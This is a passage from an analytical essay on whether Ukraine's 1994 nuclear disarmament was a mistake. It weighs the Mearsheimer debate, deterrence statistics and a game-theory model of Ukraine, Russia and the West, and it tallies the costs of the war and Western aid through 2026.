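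This leaves the negotiators with a problem they did not have in 1994, when Russia willingly signed a document in which it gave up nothing. Russia may not accept a guarantee strong enough for Ukraine, and Pifer told Averre that guarantees drawn up within Russia's limits would be meaningless. He sees more room for agreement on confidence-building measures and on limits for intermediate-range missiles, some of which Russia has proposed itself. Those might make another war less likely, but they would not settle who would help Ukraine if one began.

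Time is also short because Washington wants an agreement by January 2027, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026). On 4 December, Kushner reported further progress on the guarantees after talks with Ukrainian, European and NATO officials, but the governments had not published a text.

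## Would nuclear weapons have protected Ukraine?

Russia attacked Ukraine after it had given up its nuclear weapons, and many people have concluded that Russia would not have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine. In the second half of 2014, 49 per cent of Ukrainians wanted their country to become a nuclear state again, according to a poll that Sinovets and Budjeryn cite. The previous high was 33 per cent, in 1994. The weapons might have helped, but the invasion alone doesn't show that. The answer also depends on what Russia and the West would have done in the 1990s if Ukraine had tried to keep them.

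### The 1993 debate

Two American scholars argued about this in the summer of 1993, before the Rada had ratified START I. The case for a nuclear Ukraine came from Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, and had four premises:

- Russia and Ukraine would probably fall out. They shared a long, unprotected border and disagreed about Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine.
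- Ukraine could not build an army able to stop Russia, which was about three times as powerful by population and industrial output.
- No Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee.
- Russia would not dare to conquer a nuclear-armed Ukraine, because a country about to lose its independence might well use its weapons.

Mearsheimer did not want every country to have the bomb, because he thought small states might be unable to protect their arsenals, which would tempt an enemy to strike first. To show that Ukraine could protect its arsenal, he imagined a surprise Russian attack that destroyed all its bombers and 90 per cent of its 176 missiles. The 18 remaining missiles would carry 128 warheads. If only a tenth of the warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities.

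This calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch whatever survived, which it could not do in 1993. It also depends heavily on the ageing SS-19s. Without them, the same attack would have left Ukraine with about five SS-24s, which could not hit European Russia.

Steven Miller of Harvard replied in the same issue of Foreign Affairs. In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, he disputed two claims, that the weapons would bring peace to the region and that they would make Ukraine safer, though he granted that neither was trivial. Mearsheimer's article lists the main objections to his own proposal:

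- Russia might attack Ukraine to stop it from becoming a nuclear power.
- Ukraine might not manage to build a secure force or look after it responsibly.
- Other countries might follow its example, and the NPT would suffer.
- Even a small chance of nuclear war might be worse than a larger chance of a conventional one.

Mearsheimer agreed that a nuclear Ukraine would damage the NPT, but thought that preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine mattered more. He called nuclear deterrence a "Faustian bargain", attractive only because a war between great powers seemed worse. He and his critics therefore disagreed partly about facts and partly about which risk to accept.

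Events since 1993 have tested some of his predictions.

| Mearsheimer's prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Relations with Russia would worsen, perhaps over Crimea | Correct, though it took 20 years for Russia to attack |
| The West would not guarantee Ukraine's security | Correct |
| Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did | Wrong by the end of 1994 |
| Ukraine's army would eventually lose to Russia's | Wrong so far, though Russia has taken a large part of the country |
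| Russia would not attack to stop Ukraine from becoming a nuclear power | Never tested |
| Ukrainian nuclear weapons would deter Russia | Never tested |

He was right about the danger, but his remedy is still untested. He also wrongly predicted what Ukraine would do, which weakens his argument a little. He expected a threatened state to keep its weapons because survival comes first, but Ukraine's leaders had other priorities too.

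### Three steps to a successful deterrent

The weapons would have protected Ukraine only if it had gained a force it could launch and maintain, and had avoided a Russian strike or ruinous isolation during the years spent building that force. The force would then have had to deter both a limited seizure, as in Crimea, and a full invasion.

If the chances were 50, 60 and 70 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, the chance of all three would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the table shows how the result changes with other values.

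| Assumption | Working force | Gets through the transition | Deters Russia | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Ukraine finds the money and expertise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Russia or the West reacts harshly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Ukraine needs to deter only a full invasion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Everything looks promising | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

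People who say that Russia would never have invaded a nuclear power are usually thinking only about deterrence, the last step in any plan to protect Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Someone who is confident about that step but doubtful about the earlier ones should still expect the plan to fail.

The table is also based on the assumption that Russia would otherwise attack, which nobody knew in 1994. If a careful official had put the chance of a major Russian attack over the next thirty years at one in five, the chance that the weapons would prevent a war was 0.2 × 0.21, or about 4 per cent. The chance that Ukraine would build a force and run into serious trouble while doing so was 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. On these figures, keeping the weapons was about five times as likely to cause a crisis in the 1990s as to prevent a war later. This doesn't settle whether Ukraine should have kept them, because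 the war of 2022 was far worse than sanctions would have been, though a Russian strike on the missile silos might also have been very bad.

### Getting through the 1990s

Ukraine had the scientific skill to build a nuclear force, but doing so would have taken money and time. A 1993 Ukrainian study, reported by War on the Rocks, concluded that the country could be enriching uranium within five to seven years. Ukraine would also have needed tritium, a radioactive gas that many warheads use and that decays by half about every 12 years. *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* (Moore, 2014) argues that the need for tritium would have been the main limit on Ukraine's warheads, because the recognised nuclear powers would not have supplied it.

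Russia might have attacked before Ukraine was able to launch its missiles. Mearsheimer argued that an attack would be too risky for Moscow, because it could never be sure that Ukraine would not fire a few warheads back, and because fallout would drift into Russia. He thought the warheads would deter Russia even before the force was fully operational. But a government that cannot yet launch its missiles has a strong reason to hide this, and its enemy has a strong reason to strike before that changes.

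Kyiv could not have relied on secrecy either. Sinovets and Budjeryn mention reports that Russian officers and the CIA detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the launch system in 1993. The reports are unconfirmed, and Russia may have exaggerated them to raise the alarm. If it did, it would hardly have ignored signs of more serious interference.

Moore thinks Russia would probably have acted eventually to protect its interests. The Daily Beast compares this to Cuba, where President Kennedy risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles close to the United States. Moscow had also recently threatened Kyiv with force. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) reports that the leaders of the August 1991 coup sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to warn that the army would move in unless Ukraine obeyed.

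The Russian army was in poor shape in the 1990s and lost a war in Chechnya, a region of about a million people. If Ukraine had tried to keep its nuclear weapons, it therefore seems more likely that Russia would have responded with sabotage, a cut in fuel supplies or a limited strike than with an invasion.

Retargeting the missiles would itself have been provocative. Moore quotes President Kuchma asking the Rada in 1994 whom Ukraine's weapons were aimed at, and how the rest of the world would react if Ukraine chose an enemy to target while nobody was targeting Ukraine.

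### Crimea and Kyiv

A nuclear-armed Ukraine might still have lost Crimea. Russia took the peninsula in about three weeks and killed very few people. To prevent this with a nuclear threat, Kyiv would have had to convince Moscow that Ukraine would risk its own destruction over a peninsula where many people sympathized with Russia. Geoffrey Pyatt, then the American ambassador in Kyiv, said he was sure that nuclear weapons would not have influenced Russia's decision. He had an interest in discouraging Ukrainians from wanting the bomb, but his claim is plausible.

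It is also unclear who would have made the threat. Moscow still recognised Yanukovych after he fled, so for a few days two governments might have claimed the arsenal. Moore notes that Russian electronic warfare quickly cut Ukrainian commanders off from their forces in Crimea. Similar attacks on a nuclear command system could have stopped Kyiv from launching, or made a frightened officer more likely to fire.

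Mearsheimer would reply that Russia could not have been certain of any of this. An attacker has to worry about accidents and panic as well as deliberate retaliation. That uncertainty would probably have made Putin more cautious, but he could have limited the risk by moving slowly and stopping at the edge of Crimea.

The case that nuclear weapons would have deterred Russia is much stronger for 2022. Russia sent troops towards Kyiv to overthrow the government, and a government facing overthrow has less to lose by retaliating. A Ukrainian threat to destroy Moscow would have been believable if Ukraine had had a nuclear force that could survive a first strike.

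Even then, deterrence would have depended on what Putin thought. Chyba (2025) recalls in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* that senior French and German officials did not expect an invasion because they thought Russia would lose too much by it. They misjudged what Putin wanted and how much he would sacrifice for it. He also expected to take Kyiv within days, and a leader who expects his enemy to collapse may not worry enough about retaliation.

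### Nuclear states that came under attack

Several countries have attacked nuclear-armed states. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then, to recover land Israel had occupied in 1967. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them back without sending its own troops across the line.

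Ukraine provided another example in August 2024, when its army crossed into Russia's Kursk region and captured several hundred square kilometres. Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but it responded with conventional forces and took months to push the Ukrainians out. *A Nuclear War in Ukraine Would Be a Disaster for America* (Greenway and Peters, 2024) warned in December 2024 that Putin might be ready to use nuclear weapons after Washington had relaxed its limits on Ukraine's use of American missiles, but two years later he had not used them.

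All these attackers had limited aims. Egypt wanted the Sinai back and did not plan to march on Tel Aviv, and Argentina posed no threat to London. Their decisions suggest that nuclear weapons are poor protection for remote, occupied or disputed territory, which weakens the case that they would have saved Crimea. These attacks provide little evidence about whether a nuclear state has to fear conquest, since no country has tried to conquer one. Kursk is also a special case, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and had fewer new threats left to make.

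Lists like this include only attacks that took place. If nuclear weapons deterred some governments from attacking, those cases are very hard to find, so counting only the failures makes deterrence look less effective than it is.

### Statistical evidence

Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many pairs of states over many years, including pairs that never fought. They check whether war is rarer when one or both states have nuclear weapons, after allowing for differences such as wealth and distance.

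Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall sharply when both states have nuclear weapons, although smaller clashes continue. Disputes and wars are more likely when only one state has them, as was the case with Russia and Ukraine from 1996, so the result seems to support Mearsheimer.

Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, using what they considered better methods. (This is a different Miller from the one who debated Mearsheimer.) Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, but Bell and Miller found no significant difference. When only one state had nuclear weapons, they found more low-level conflict but not more war.

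An estimate can swing this much because there have been so few pairs of nuclear-armed states. Ten such pairs observed for thirty years each would give researchers 300 years of data. If an average pair of states fights once in a thousand years, there would be a 74 per cent chance of finding no wars in that data even if the weapons had no effect. Finding no wars is therefore weak evidence that deterrence works, and a single war such as Kargil can change the estimate a great deal.

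But a newer study, Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2022), supports deterrence. Suh questioned how Bell and Miller had combined very different pairs of states. Using other methods, Suh found less reliable evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive, but found that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the target of military disputes.

Two studies look at crises rather than at all pairs of states. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) covers every international crisis from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states used less violence, but nuclear weapons did little to prevent crises from starting. States that were still developing the weapons had more crises, which matters for Ukraine because it would have spent years in that position. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) compares coercive threats by states with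 and without the bomb. It concludes that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but seldom help it take something from others. If so, they might have helped Ukraine keep Crimea, but would have been much less useful for getting it back.

How vulnerable the weapons are to attack may also matter. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) includes a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any fighting could easily turn nuclear. A hastily built, vulnerable Ukrainian force might therefore have deterred Russia more than a secure one, but it would also have made nuclear war more likely if a crisis came anyway.

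None of these studies can show how likely nuclear weapons were to protect Ukraine, because most of the nuclear states in their data were strong, had a powerful ally, or had time to build their forces before anyone could stop them. Ukraine, by contrast, was a new and bankrupt country bordering Russia, the state it wanted to deter.

### Was disarming a mistake?

Bill Clinton, who helped to persuade Ukraine to disarm, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in April 2023 that he felt "terrible" about it. He said no Ukrainians believed Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept its weapons. His regret is understandable, but it is better evidence of his sense of responsibility than of whether the weapons would have worked.

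*Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* makes the stronger accusation that two American administrations and NATO pressed Ukraine to give up its only deterrent despite a credible risk of invasion. Washington did apply pressure, and it should bear some of the blame if it ignored warnings. But calling the arsenal a deterrent assumes that Ukraine could have made it into one.

Most specialists defend Ukraine's decision to disarm, or at least excuse it. The German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* argues that the leaders of 1994 chose correctly given what they knew. Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, calls the popular story that Ukraine exchanged a great arsenal for worthless promises a "facile narrative". Pifer doubts that Ukraine could have maintained a nuclear force. Moore goes furthest and believes that if Ukraine had kept the weapons,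 "far worse things would have happened long before 2014".

Moore may be too confident, since nobody can know that Russia would have attacked in the 1990s. But the defenders have the better argument overall. A working Ukrainian nuclear force would probably have deterred the full invasion of 2022, but it is much less likely that Ukraine would have reached 2022 with one. If Ukraine had defied Washington for thirty years, it also might not have received the Western weapons that helped it survive.

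An isolated Ukraine might also have become poorer and more dependent on Moscow, in which case Russia might never have felt a need to invade. But Ukraine would not then have been independent in the sense Mearsheimer meant.

### What else could Kyiv have done?

Ukraine could have removed the weapons more slowly. START I gave its members seven years from December 1994 to make their cuts, so Ukraine might have kept some warheads until late 2001. The delay could have brought it more money, but the last warheads would still have been gone more than twelve years before Russia took Crimea.

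Ukraine's chief of general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, recalled that as late as 1994 Russia's deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine under Russian operational control, with Ukraine able to block a launch. The arrangement would have preserved thousands of military jobs, but Ukraine could not have used the missiles against Russia.

Ukraine could instead have kept the means to build a bomb quickly without building one. Japan has plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and is an NPT member in good standing. In April 1992 Ukrainian scientists proposed taking the warheads apart and diluting their uranium in Ukraine, which would at least have given the country useful experience. But the United States trusted Japan far more than Ukraine, and would probably have opposed an enrichment plant. The option would also have needed plenty of warning. Ukraine could not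 have finished a bomb in the three weeks Russia took to annex Crimea, and starting one during the build-up of 2021 might have given Russia a reason to attack sooner.

Stronger conventional forces look like a better choice now than they did in 1993. Mearsheimer rejected them because they cost more than nuclear weapons and because he thought Russia would win anyway. Ukraine inherited about 750,000 Soviet troops but let its army decay, and in March 2014 its acting defence minister said only about 6,000 infantry were ready to fight. But in 2022 a much better Ukrainian army, with Western weapons and intelligence, stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv.

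In 1992, the designer of Ukraine's missiles suggested gradually replacing the SS-24s with precise conventional weapons. Ukraine has since shown what such weapons can do. In April 2022 it sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles of its own design. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and destroyed at least ten strategic bombers, according to Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). But these attacks came after deterrence had failed, and it is hard to say whether having the same weapons earlier would have deterred Putin, since he underestimated the army Ukraine already had.

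An alliance would probably have protected Ukraine best. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are much smaller than Ukraine, were also part of the Soviet Union and have no nuclear weapons, but Russia has not invaded them since they joined NATO in 2004. Lawfare notes that some people doubt the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. Even so, an attacker would have to be very sure that the United States would not use them.

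NATO was not offering Ukraine membership in 1994, and Mearsheimer warned that extending the alliance to Ukraine would enrage Russia. In 2008 NATO promised that Ukraine would join one day, but gave no date and no protection in the meantime. Two years later, under Yanukovych, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that dropped membership as a goal and committed the country to staying out of military alliances. That law was still in force when Russian soldiers appeared in Crimea.

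## In what sense did cooperation fail, and who paid?

Many people take Ukraine's fate as proof that cooperation does not work. A commentary in the Japan Times concluded that security comes from power rather than from treaties. But "cooperation failed" could mean several different things:

- Russia made a promise that nothing could force it to keep.
- The United States and the United Kingdom had too little reason to punish Russia for breaking it.
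- The whole world gained from having one fewer nuclear state, while Ukraine alone took the risk.
- Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons worked, and a separate promise of peace failed.

All four contain some truth, but none describes a failure of mutual disarmament, because Russia never agreed to give up its own weapons.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma does not fit

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals face the same choice, and each is tempted to arm while the other holds back. Russia and Ukraine faced different choices. Russia was free to keep thousands of warheads, so it could not cheat Ukraine by arming. It cheated by invading, which is not a move in the prisoner's dilemma. Ukraine also could not respond by rearming the following year, as the victim does in the repeated game.

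The two sides also delivered at different times. Russia and the United States had what they wanted by June 1996, but Ukraine needed the promises about its borders to hold indefinitely.

A sequential game, in which the players move one after another and can see what has happened so far, is a better model.

### A game with three players

Ukraine moves first and either keeps the weapons or disarms. If it disarms, Russia either respects its borders or attacks. If Russia attacks, the West (here the United States and the United Kingdom, treated as one player) either enforces the promise with its own forces or abstains. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

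| Outcome | Ukraine | Russia | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine keeps the weapons | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ukraine disarms, Russia respects its borders | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Ukraine disarms, Russia attacks, the West enforces | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ukraine disarms, Russia attacks, the West abstains | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Such a game is solved by working backward from the last move. Once Russia has attacked, the West gets 5 by abstaining and 3 by fighting a nuclear power, so it abstains. Russia foresees this and attacks, since it gets 8 by attacking and 5 by holding back. Ukraine foresees that disarming would lead to an attack and leave it with 0, so it keeps its weapons and gets 4.

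All three players would have been better off if Ukraine had disarmed and Russia had left it alone. Promises could not secure this outcome because of the same commitment problem as before, since Russia would have done better by later breaking its promise.

Ukraine did disarm, so the simple version must leave something out. The most obvious omission is that nobody in 1994 knew what Russia would want in 2014. If q is the probability that Russia will one day have a government that prefers to attack, disarming is worth 6(1 − q) to Ukraine on average. This is more than the 4 it gets from keeping the weapons if q is below one third. If sanctions and ageing missiles made the weapons worth only 2, Ukraine should have disarmed at any q below two thirds. It could therefore have chosen sensibly and still ended up with 0 when Russia attacked.

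The next table shows how the solution changes when one payoff changes and everyone again knows what the others want.

| Change | If Russia attacks, the West | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Abstains | Attacks | Keeps the weapons |
| Russia gains less from an unopposed attack (4 instead of 8) | Abstains | Respects the borders | Disarms |
| Abstaining costs the West more (2 instead of 5) | Enforces | Respects the borders | Disarms |
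| Keeping the weapons becomes disastrous for Ukraine (−1 instead of 4) | Abstains | Attacks | Disarms |

The negotiators of 1994 were mostly counting on Russia having little to gain, as was probably true under Yeltsin.

When allied troops are stationed in a country, some of them will probably die on the first day of an invasion, and their government will then find it very hard to stay out of the war.

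In the last row, a state under enough pressure may disarm even though it expects an attack. Its signature on an agreement therefore does not show that the agreement makes it safe.

### How likely did enforcement have to be?

To be deterred, Russia did not need to be certain that the West would act. If e is the probability of enforcement, an attack is worth 8(1 − e) + e to Russia. That is less than the 5 it gets from not attacking once e is above about 43 per cent (3/7).

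Sending arms and imposing sanctions is a milder punishment. Suppose these would leave Russia with 4 after an attack, instead of the 1 it would get if Western troops fought. Russia would still do better to respect the borders if it were sure of being punished, but because the punishment is weaker, it would now have to think punishment at least 75 per cent likely to be deterred.

In 2022, Russia had little reason to expect a strong response to an invasion of Ukraine. Budjeryn, quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine trusted the West. Now everyone wants nukes*, called the Obama administration's response to the seizure of Crimea "not even a proper wrist slapping". Germany went on to build a second gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic. *How Not To End A War* (Erath, 2026) argues that the Minsk ceasefire, which froze the front lines in eastern Ukraine for almost eight years, taught Moscow that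 aggression can be rewarded and that other countries' fear of nuclear war is useful.

Erath's account leaves out the sanctions that Western countries imposed in 2014, which did cost Russia something. But nothing in that response suggested that aid would reach the scale it did in 2022. Russia therefore probably expected much less punishment than Ukraine's supporters imposed, and punishment cannot deter an attacker who does not expect it.

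Russia might have attacked anyway. If Putin valued control of Ukraine at 20 instead of 8, only a near-certain prospect of arms and sanctions would have deterred him. Either a misjudgement or a very strong desire for control would have led to an invasion, so we cannot tell from the war which it was.

### Free riding

Governments that want an aggressor punished may each prefer that another government do it. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 if an aggressor failed, and that defeating it costs 30. Together they would gain 100, but none would pay 30 alone to gain 10. Economists call a state that enjoys the benefit and leaves the cost to others a free rider. If one of the ten had more at stake and would gain 40, it would pay the 30 by itself, and the other nine could contribute nothing.

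For three years the United States came close to playing that part. It gave Ukraine an average of €17.3 billion a year in military aid and €13.3 billion in other aid, according to Kiel Institute data in Zaikova's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*. In 2025, the first year of Trump's second term, the institute recorded a single American package of €0.4 billion.

European governments then paid more. Their military aid in 2025 was 67 per cent above the average of the previous three years, and total aid stayed fairly stable, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). This suggests that some of them had been relying on the United States and could have given more earlier. But they may also have given more because they had become more frightened, and their arms factories had needed time to expand.

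The burden is uneven within Europe as well. Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands formed the core group of military donors in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Germany triples, Britain doubles*. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2025) found that Italy and Spain contributed very little. A country that expects to gain little from Russia's defeat, and pays little, is not really a free rider. Spain may expect to gain little because it is far from Russia, but the Netherlands is not close to Russia either and is still a core donor.

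China and France also gave Ukraine assurances in 1994, in separate documents. France has sent Ukraine weapons, while China has traded heavily with Russia throughout the war.

Washington and London had never promised to fight, but Budjeryn thinks the signatories could have used the Budapest Memorandum as a framework for cooperation. Instead they left it "shelved for 20 years". Regular meetings about Ukraine's security would have required almost nothing of them, and might at least have forced the three governments to decide what they would do before Russian soldiers appeared in Crimea.

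### What the war has cost

UN News reported that by November 2026 almost 18,000 civilians had died in Ukraine and almost 58,000 had been injured. In the first ten months of 2026, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries, a combined total 63 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025. Missiles and long-range drones caused more than half of October's casualties.

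Military deaths are much harder to count. For Russia, the estimates depend mainly on the method:

- Journalists had confirmed 242,747 deaths by name up to late August 2026, as Basmat (2026) reported in *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. They rely on obituaries and other public sources, so this is a minimum.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated about 450,000 deaths up to June 2026, according to Radio Svoboda's *Втрати Росії й України у війні перевищили 2 мільйони людей* ("Russia's and Ukraine's war losses exceed 2 million people").
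- The highest of the three is in Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026). It includes missing soldiers for the first time and draws on a database that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency, which Meduza considers very likely authentic.

CSIS estimates that 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers have died, which may be too low. In January 2026 Meduza cited lists naming 87,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed and 85,900 missing. The total was already about 130,000 if half of the missing had died, and about 170,000 if nearly all had.

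In January 2026, Russia held about 120,000 square kilometres, a fifth of Ukraine, according to CSIS figures in the Odessa Journal. It had taken 75,000 of these since February 2022 and the rest earlier. The share has barely changed. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* gives a net Russian loss of roughly 400 square kilometres in April and May 2026, and *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reports further net losses of territory in September and October.

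The World Bank, the United Nations, the European Commission and Ukraine's government jointly estimated the direct physical damage through 2024 at $176 billion, and the cost of recovery over the following decade at $524 billion. Almost two more years of bombing have certainly increased the cost.

Only part of the war's losses resulted from disarming. If keeping the weapons had had a 21 per cent chance of protecting Ukraine, the illustrative figure used earlier, then the expected loss from giving them up was about a fifth of the total, or about $110 billion of the recovery costs and a similar share of the deaths. Ukraine would probably have suffered the rest anyway.

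Russians have suffered heavily too, and many more Russian than Ukrainian soldiers have died, but their government chose the war. Russia has done far worse than the payoff of 8 it might have expected from an unopposed attack.

### Aid as partial enforcement

Ukraine's supporters sent aid rather than fighting or abstaining. The table gives the main totals since February 2022. The American figures come from Masters's *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine*, the EU figure from PISM's *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine*, and the British figures from the UK government's *UK Support to Ukraine* (2026).

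| Donor | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $196 billion | All spending that Congress made available in connection with the war by June 2026. About $127 billion of aid directly supports Ukraine. |
| European Union and its members | €195 billion | Military, financial and humanitarian aid. It probably leaves out a €90 billion loan that EU members finalised in April 2026. |
| United Kingdom | Up to £25 billion | £16 billion in military aid, £5.6 billion in other aid and up to £3.5 billion in cover for exports |

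These totals are not strictly comparable, and governments have an incentive to report large ones. Germany reports €100 billion in bilateral aid, but the Kiel Institute's *Only EUR 41.7 Billion of Germany's EUR 100 Billion Went to Ukraine* found that €35.9 billion of it was spent inside Germany, largely on refugees, and €22 billion was military aid still to come.

Pifer told Euromaidan Press that the Biden administration's aid was "certainly consistent with what we were talking about 30 years ago". That seems fair, given how vague the Americans had been. The aid helped Ukraine survive as an independent state, and at its height cost the United States roughly 0.1 per cent of national output a year. But it has not restored Ukraine's borders, which were the subject of the memorandum.

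Donors limited their help partly because they feared Russia's nuclear weapons. Budjeryn says that they weighed the risk that Russia would respond to each new type of weapon with a nuclear strike, and that Ukraine lost opportunities and lives because of the delays. Russia's arsenal therefore made it riskier to enforce a promise that Russia had made in return for Ukraine's promise to disarm.

Sanctions are another part of enforcement. The British government claims that British, American and EU sanctions have denied Russia at least $450 billion, enough to pay for about two years of the invasion. Governments have an incentive to exaggerate their policies' success, and Russia was still fighting in December 2026.

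This kind of enforcement has its own commitment problem, because a donor can stop giving aid. Masters writes that Ukraine had almost run out of interceptor missiles by mid-October 2026 and that the Trump administration had not approved sending more by 21 October. Ukraine also reported losing early warning of ballistic missile attacks. President Zelensky accused Washington of causing the disruptions deliberately, and Washington denied this.

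European money can only partly make up for this. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026) reports that American stockpiles supplied more than 90 per cent of the aid that allies bought through NATO's main purchasing scheme in the first half of 2026. There are few alternatives to the Patriot air defence system. In 2025 the United States reportedly made military aid conditional on a deal over Ukraine's minerals. If so, it came close to the economic coercion that the memorandum forbids.

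### One fewer nuclear state

Nearly every government benefited when Ukraine disarmed, because there were fewer weapons to steal or launch by mistake and the NPT survived its 1995 review without a new nuclear power in Europe. Ukraine benefited too, but it was the only country that gave up a possible defence against Russia. The political scientist Andreas Umland complains that the NPT lets Russia build warheads but forbids Russia's victim to do the same.

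The other members could have insured Ukraine against that risk. On the illustrative figures used earlier, disarming raised the chance of war by about 4 percentage points. With recovery costs of $524 billion, the expected cost of this added risk was about $22 billion, or $115 million for each of the NPT's roughly 190 members. Nobody in 1994 could have known these figures, and they exclude the value of lives lost. Still, $115 million is a small sum for a rich country, and the $22 billion total is far more than the value of the fuel and dismantling aid Ukraine received.

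Non-proliferation succeeded, and the countries that wanted Ukraine to disarm got their half of the bargain in full. All the warheads left Ukraine, Russia delivered the fuel, and Ukraine was still a member of the NPT in December 2026. But the promise of peace failed, and it was part of the same bargain, because the Rada had made security guarantees a condition of joining the treaty.

### Have other countries changed course?

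By December 2026 no country had openly built nuclear weapons because of Ukraine's fate, though secret preparations would be hard to detect. Leaders and commentators often say that Ukraine's example will persuade other countries to build them, but the evidence is mostly about opinion or about countries seeking outside protection.

In a December 2024 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 73 per cent of people in Ukraine supported restoring the country's nuclear arsenal, Euromaidan Press reports. When the question mentioned Western sanctions and the loss of support, 46 per cent still did. Zelensky has said that Ukraine needs either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, and that it chooses NATO.

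In December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 71 per cent of South Koreans surveyed by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs favoured a South Korean nuclear arsenal. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found about 76 per cent in favour in 2025. The surveys worded their questions differently, but the war clearly did not create this opinion, and North Korea is a more obvious cause. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb in January 2023. Three months later he reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT, and Washington agreed to consult Seoul more closely about nuclear planning.

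Poland has looked for protection from its allies. In March 2025 its president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there, and its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland was talking to France about the French deterrent. President Macron had just offered to discuss extending that deterrent to the rest of Europe.

Macron made his offer three years after the invasion but only days after Trump had quarrelled with Zelensky in the White House and suspended military aid, which suggests that he was responding more to Trump than to the invasion. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also traces the new interest in nuclear weapons among American allies to Trump and the unreliability of the United States. The war still matters to this explanation, because Ukraine is where European governments saw American support disappear.

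European governments have also changed some policies. In mid-2025 the United Kingdom decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs and agreed with France that the two countries could coordinate their nuclear forces. Finland and Sweden responded most clearly to the invasion. After decades outside alliances, both applied to join NATO within three months, choosing allied protection over developing their own nuclear weapons.

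Iran complicates any lesson from Ukraine. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. Iran had enriched uranium well beyond ordinary civilian needs but had no bomb. A government could conclude that it needs nuclear weapons to avoid being attacked, or that trying to get them invites an attack. Ukraine would have faced that second danger in the 1990s if it had pursued its own nuclear weapons. If another country builds a bomb in the next few years, it will be very hard to say whether the war in Ukraine or the war in Iran persuaded it.

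Iran was also the main reason that the 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on it.

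The war in Ukraine played a smaller part. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops were occupying. In 2026 the conference president dropped a paragraph about the plant, apparently to satisfy Russia, but the conference still reached no consensus. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) suggests that something else might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. The 2015 conference failed over the Middle East, long before the full-scale invasion, so the war cannot be the only cause of the treaty's troubles.

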